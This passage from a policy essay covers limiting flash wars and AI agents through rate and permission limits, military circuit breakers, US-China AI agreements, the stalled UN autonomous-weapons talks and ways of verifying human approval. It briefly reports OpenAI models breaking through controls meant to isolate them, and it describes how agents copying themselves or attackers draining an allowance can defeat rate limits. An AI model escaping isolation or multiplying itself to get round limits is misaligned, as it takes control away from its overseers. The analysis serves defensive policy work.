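Directives would do more to establish responsibility than to prevent a flash war. Both fleets in the strait could have sensible directives that permitted return fire, and obeying them would lead to the battle. To slow the exchange, a directive would have to limit the response, for example by letting each boat return fire twice before it needed new permission from a commander.

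### Rate and permission limits for AI agents

A limit on how often a system may act is just as useful for AI agents. The harm an agent can do before anyone stops it is at most

actions per hour × response time in hours × harm per action

Suppose an agent that defends a hospital's network begins to disconnect healthy laptops, and the staff need half an hour to notice and stop it. At one laptop a second, it would disconnect 1,800. If the hospital limited it to one disconnection every six minutes, it would disconnect five.

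A rate limit reduces the number of actions an agent can take, and a permission limit reduces the harm each action can do. An agent without a login for the patient-record server can't easily shut that server down, even if an attacker tricks it into trying. Both limits are stronger if separate software enforces them than if the agent only has instructions to follow them. Even enforced limits can fail, as in July, when OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them.

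A rate limit can fail in other ways. An agent that can start a hundred copies of itself has a hundred times the allowance, unless the limit covers all the copies together. An attacker can use up the allowance by setting off false alarms on unimportant laptops, then attack a valuable one while the agent has to wait. In a real outbreak, a defence that isolates one laptop every six minutes is almost useless. The hospital might therefore exempt alarms that are rarely false and set a strict limit for everything else.

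Rate limits can also slow the attack. In 2002 Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories proposed a "throttle" that lets a computer contact about one unfamiliar machine a second and delays any further new connections. Ordinary users would seldom notice, because their computers mostly contact the same few machines. If every vulnerable machine had been limited to one address a second instead of Slammer's 4,000, the number of infections would have taken more than nine hours to double instead of 8.5 seconds, and people could have responded in time.

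The throttle works only if nearly everyone has it. With half the machines throttled, the number of Slammer infections would still have doubled about every 17 seconds. A throttle restricts outgoing traffic, so a company that installs one mainly protects other companies and has little reason to go first. A software maker can solve this by giving the limit to all its customers at once. Microsoft put a related limit into Windows XP in 2004 but later removed it.

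### Circuit breakers for armed forces

In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose something similar for war, a circuit breaker that pauses or scales back attacks when a battle grows too fast. It would act on autonomous weapons and on the software that advises commanders, but surveillance would continue so that commanders could find out what was happening. Arms treaties would require every country to build it into its military AI.

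The breaker needs an "escalation metric", a number that shows how fast a conflict is growing. The essay suggests basing it on increases in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. It gives no formula. In an invented example, the metric adds one point each time the number of boats firing doubles, two for each new area of fighting and three for each new kind of weapon, and the breaker pauses all attacks if the score passes six within ten minutes. A clash that grows from two boats to sixteen scores three. If it spreads to another part of the strait, the score rises to five, and the first missile raises it to eight and triggers the pause.

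An aggressor can stay below that threshold. If he sinks one boat an hour in the same place with the same guns, he scores almost nothing but has sunk 24 by the next day. Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge this problem and suggest a metric that also detects subtler aggression, and rules that let the defender respond in proportion. But in a flash war, every action could be a proportionate response to the one before, so this exception might allow the kind of war the breaker is supposed to stop.

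They also admit that, unlike a stock exchange's breaker, it would have no central operator. Each army would calculate the score from its own sensors, which the enemy would try to deceive, so one side might reach the threshold while the other was still well below it. An army that was losing might open a new front just to trigger the pause. An army that expected a pause might fire everything it had before it began, much as investors reportedly rushed to sell before China's trading halts in 2016.

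A navy could still install a breaker on its own boats, and this would sometimes be enough. If the battle began by accident and the rival's boats fire only when attacked, the shooting stops once one side pauses. If the rival is attacking deliberately, the pause costs the navy boats. Suppose that avoiding an accidental war is worth 100 and the lost boats are worth 20. With q as the probability that the clash is an accident, pausing is better if

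100q > 20(1 − q)

which means that q must be above one in six. For a navy that would lose its whole fleet during the pause, the 20 might be 500, and q would have to be above five in six. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept the risk of short-term defeats as the price of keeping a skirmish from becoming a war. A government would find that easier to accept if the pause stopped only its attacks and left its missile defences running.

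They suggest that the Pentagon's AI office begin by simulating how battles escalate and testing breakers in those simulations, which needs no treaty.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have discussed human control of military AI several times, but they have put less in writing than news reports may suggest.

| Date | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi |
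| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | In both governments' published texts |
| September 2026 | A future memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication | In China's published text, as an intention |
| 19 November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | In China's written account, as a remark by Xi |
| 20 November 2026 | People should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Spoken account by the US Treasury secretary |

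The 2024 statement is the clearest because both sides published it and it is about a specific decision. But it does not cover drones, ships or conventional missiles.

The spoken account from November 2026 covers more and is much less exact. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what Scott Bessent told CNBC after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a person. Taken literally, the first version would forbid a Phalanx gun from firing on its own, while the last would allow a drone boat to start a skirmish on its own. "Involved" might also mean only that an officer switched the system on earlier that day.

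China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, although it records other points as agreed by both sides, and it does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A binding agreement does not look close, since Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

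### The channel for AI incidents

The two governments announced the incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, in which the two countries agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the American wording, which is almost the same but uses "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither passage defines an incident or specifies who would answer a call and how soon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details, but quotes a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who sees the military contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability outlast the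 two leaders' friendship.

Such a channel would shorten the time a government needs to understand an event. It couldn't stop a fight between two groups of drones that exchange fire every ten seconds, because the fight would be over before an interpreter joined the call. It could help each government decide afterwards whether the other meant to attack. For example, an American officer might explain that a sensor had mistaken sunlight for a rocket, and send the recording.

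The other side may not answer the call, however. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A caller may also be lying, so a government that has lost a ship will want evidence. A channel needs both sides' consent, but neither gives up weapons or any response time, which may be why they could agree on it.

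### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could go further and require a person to be involved in each attack. Governments have discussed this in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and has 128 member states. In September 2026 the convention's group of experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules, but left open whether they would be binding.

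Many governments wanted a treaty next. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, circulated a plan for 30 days of negotiations and a draft by 2028. Seven countries had asked for a draft in 2027. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

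But the convention works by consensus, so one member can block a decision. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American opposition as well. On 21 November, the conference adopted a weaker mandate, which asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that, according to the *Guardian*, "may not carry any legal obligations". Governments have therefore agreed to write rules, but have not decided what the rules will require or whether they will be binding.

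At the experts' session in March, the American delegation objected to the phrase "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care". "Control" suggests that a commander can stop a swarm after launching it, but she can use judgement and care by thinking carefully before the launch, even if she can't stop the swarm afterwards. The American phrase would therefore permit most of the systems that could fight a flash war.

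The states that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, as other states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia, which shows that states may abandon restraint when their most threatening neighbour has not agreed to it. Requiring human control of weapons has a similar disadvantage. If the enemy jams its radio link, a drone that must wait for approval becomes useless, while one that chooses its own targets can keep operating.

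### Checking that a person is in the loop

Even a strict treaty would be hard to enforce. Suppose a drone boat sends its operator a picture of each target and waits for her to press "approve". An engineer could change the program so that the boat fires if she doesn't answer within a second. The boat, its aerials and the operator's screen would look the same. Inspectors could read the program, but the navy could change it the next day.

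Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international cooperation. Its inspectors can visit factories, count containers and test samples for traces of banned chemicals. Software leaves no such traces, and a navy would not willingly show a rival the program that controls its weapons, since the rival would look for ways to defeat it. The program may also change soon after an inspection. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change too often to be tested once and then used indefinitely.

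Records offer a partial remedy. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that states keep sealed records of what the operator saw and did in each attack. A state could calculate a short code from each record and give only the code to an inspection body. The record itself could stay secret unless inspectors asked about that attack, and they could then detect any later alteration because the record would no longer match its code. If 20 of a navy's 200 attacks had no human approval and inspectors checked ten at random, they would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the 20.

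But those checks would come after the attacks. An operator might also have pressed the button without understanding the picture, and the records might not reveal that. Her response time would be some evidence. Boats that regularly fired back in less than half a second, for example, could hardly have been waiting for a person. A navy that wanted to cheat could program its boats to pause for three seconds, although it would then lose some of the speed it gained by cheating.

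It is easier to check where weapons are than how they are controlled. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest an agreement on autonomous vehicles modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. They also discuss keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. If two navies kept their armed drone boats 20 km apart, radar could confirm the distance, and a boat that fired at a reflection would probably hit nothing. Neither navy would need to know whether the other's boats could fire without human approval.

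### Acting alone and acting together

The measures differ in how much they achieve if the rival does nothing.

| Measure | Benefit to a side that acts alone | What the rival's consent would add |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and targets | Fewer mistaken attacks by its own weapons | Fewer mistaken attacks on it |
| Rate and permission limits on agents | Less damage from its own agents | Little, since criminals would not keep to them |
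| Military circuit breaker | Can end an accidental clash, but is dangerous in a deliberate attack | Both sides stop, if they measure the same thing |
| Minimum distance between forces | Some warning time, which the rival can remove by moving closer | Warning time that both can check by radar |
| Incident channel | None | A quicker explanation after an accident |
| Required human approval | Fewer mistakes, but slower fire and dependence on a radio link | Less reason to automate, if each can check the other |

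A measure that a country adopts alone needs no inspectors and can begin at once, but it is also easy to abandon. According to Kane and Chaudhry, in January the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless they are set by statute. A treaty would be harder to drop quietly, and a domestic statute would provide some of the same protection without a rival's signature.

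The safest unilateral measures make a side less vulnerable instead of slowing its weapons. Missile submarines let a government wait before it retaliates, and a divided computer network gives a company time to find an intruder. Neither depends on an opponent's promises. In the navies' game, such measures raise the score of a side that keeps human review against a rival that automates. Similarly, a central bank's promise of automatic loans can reduce investors' reasons to join a run without requiring their agreement.

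Limits that slow a side down in combat are harder to adopt alone, so an agreement is more useful for those. A navy could start with limits that barely slow it down. It might confine automatic fire to incoming missiles, announce the limit and invite the rival's officers to watch an exercise. The officers couldn't be sure that the software would stay the same, but they would have better grounds for restraint than a remark on television would give them.
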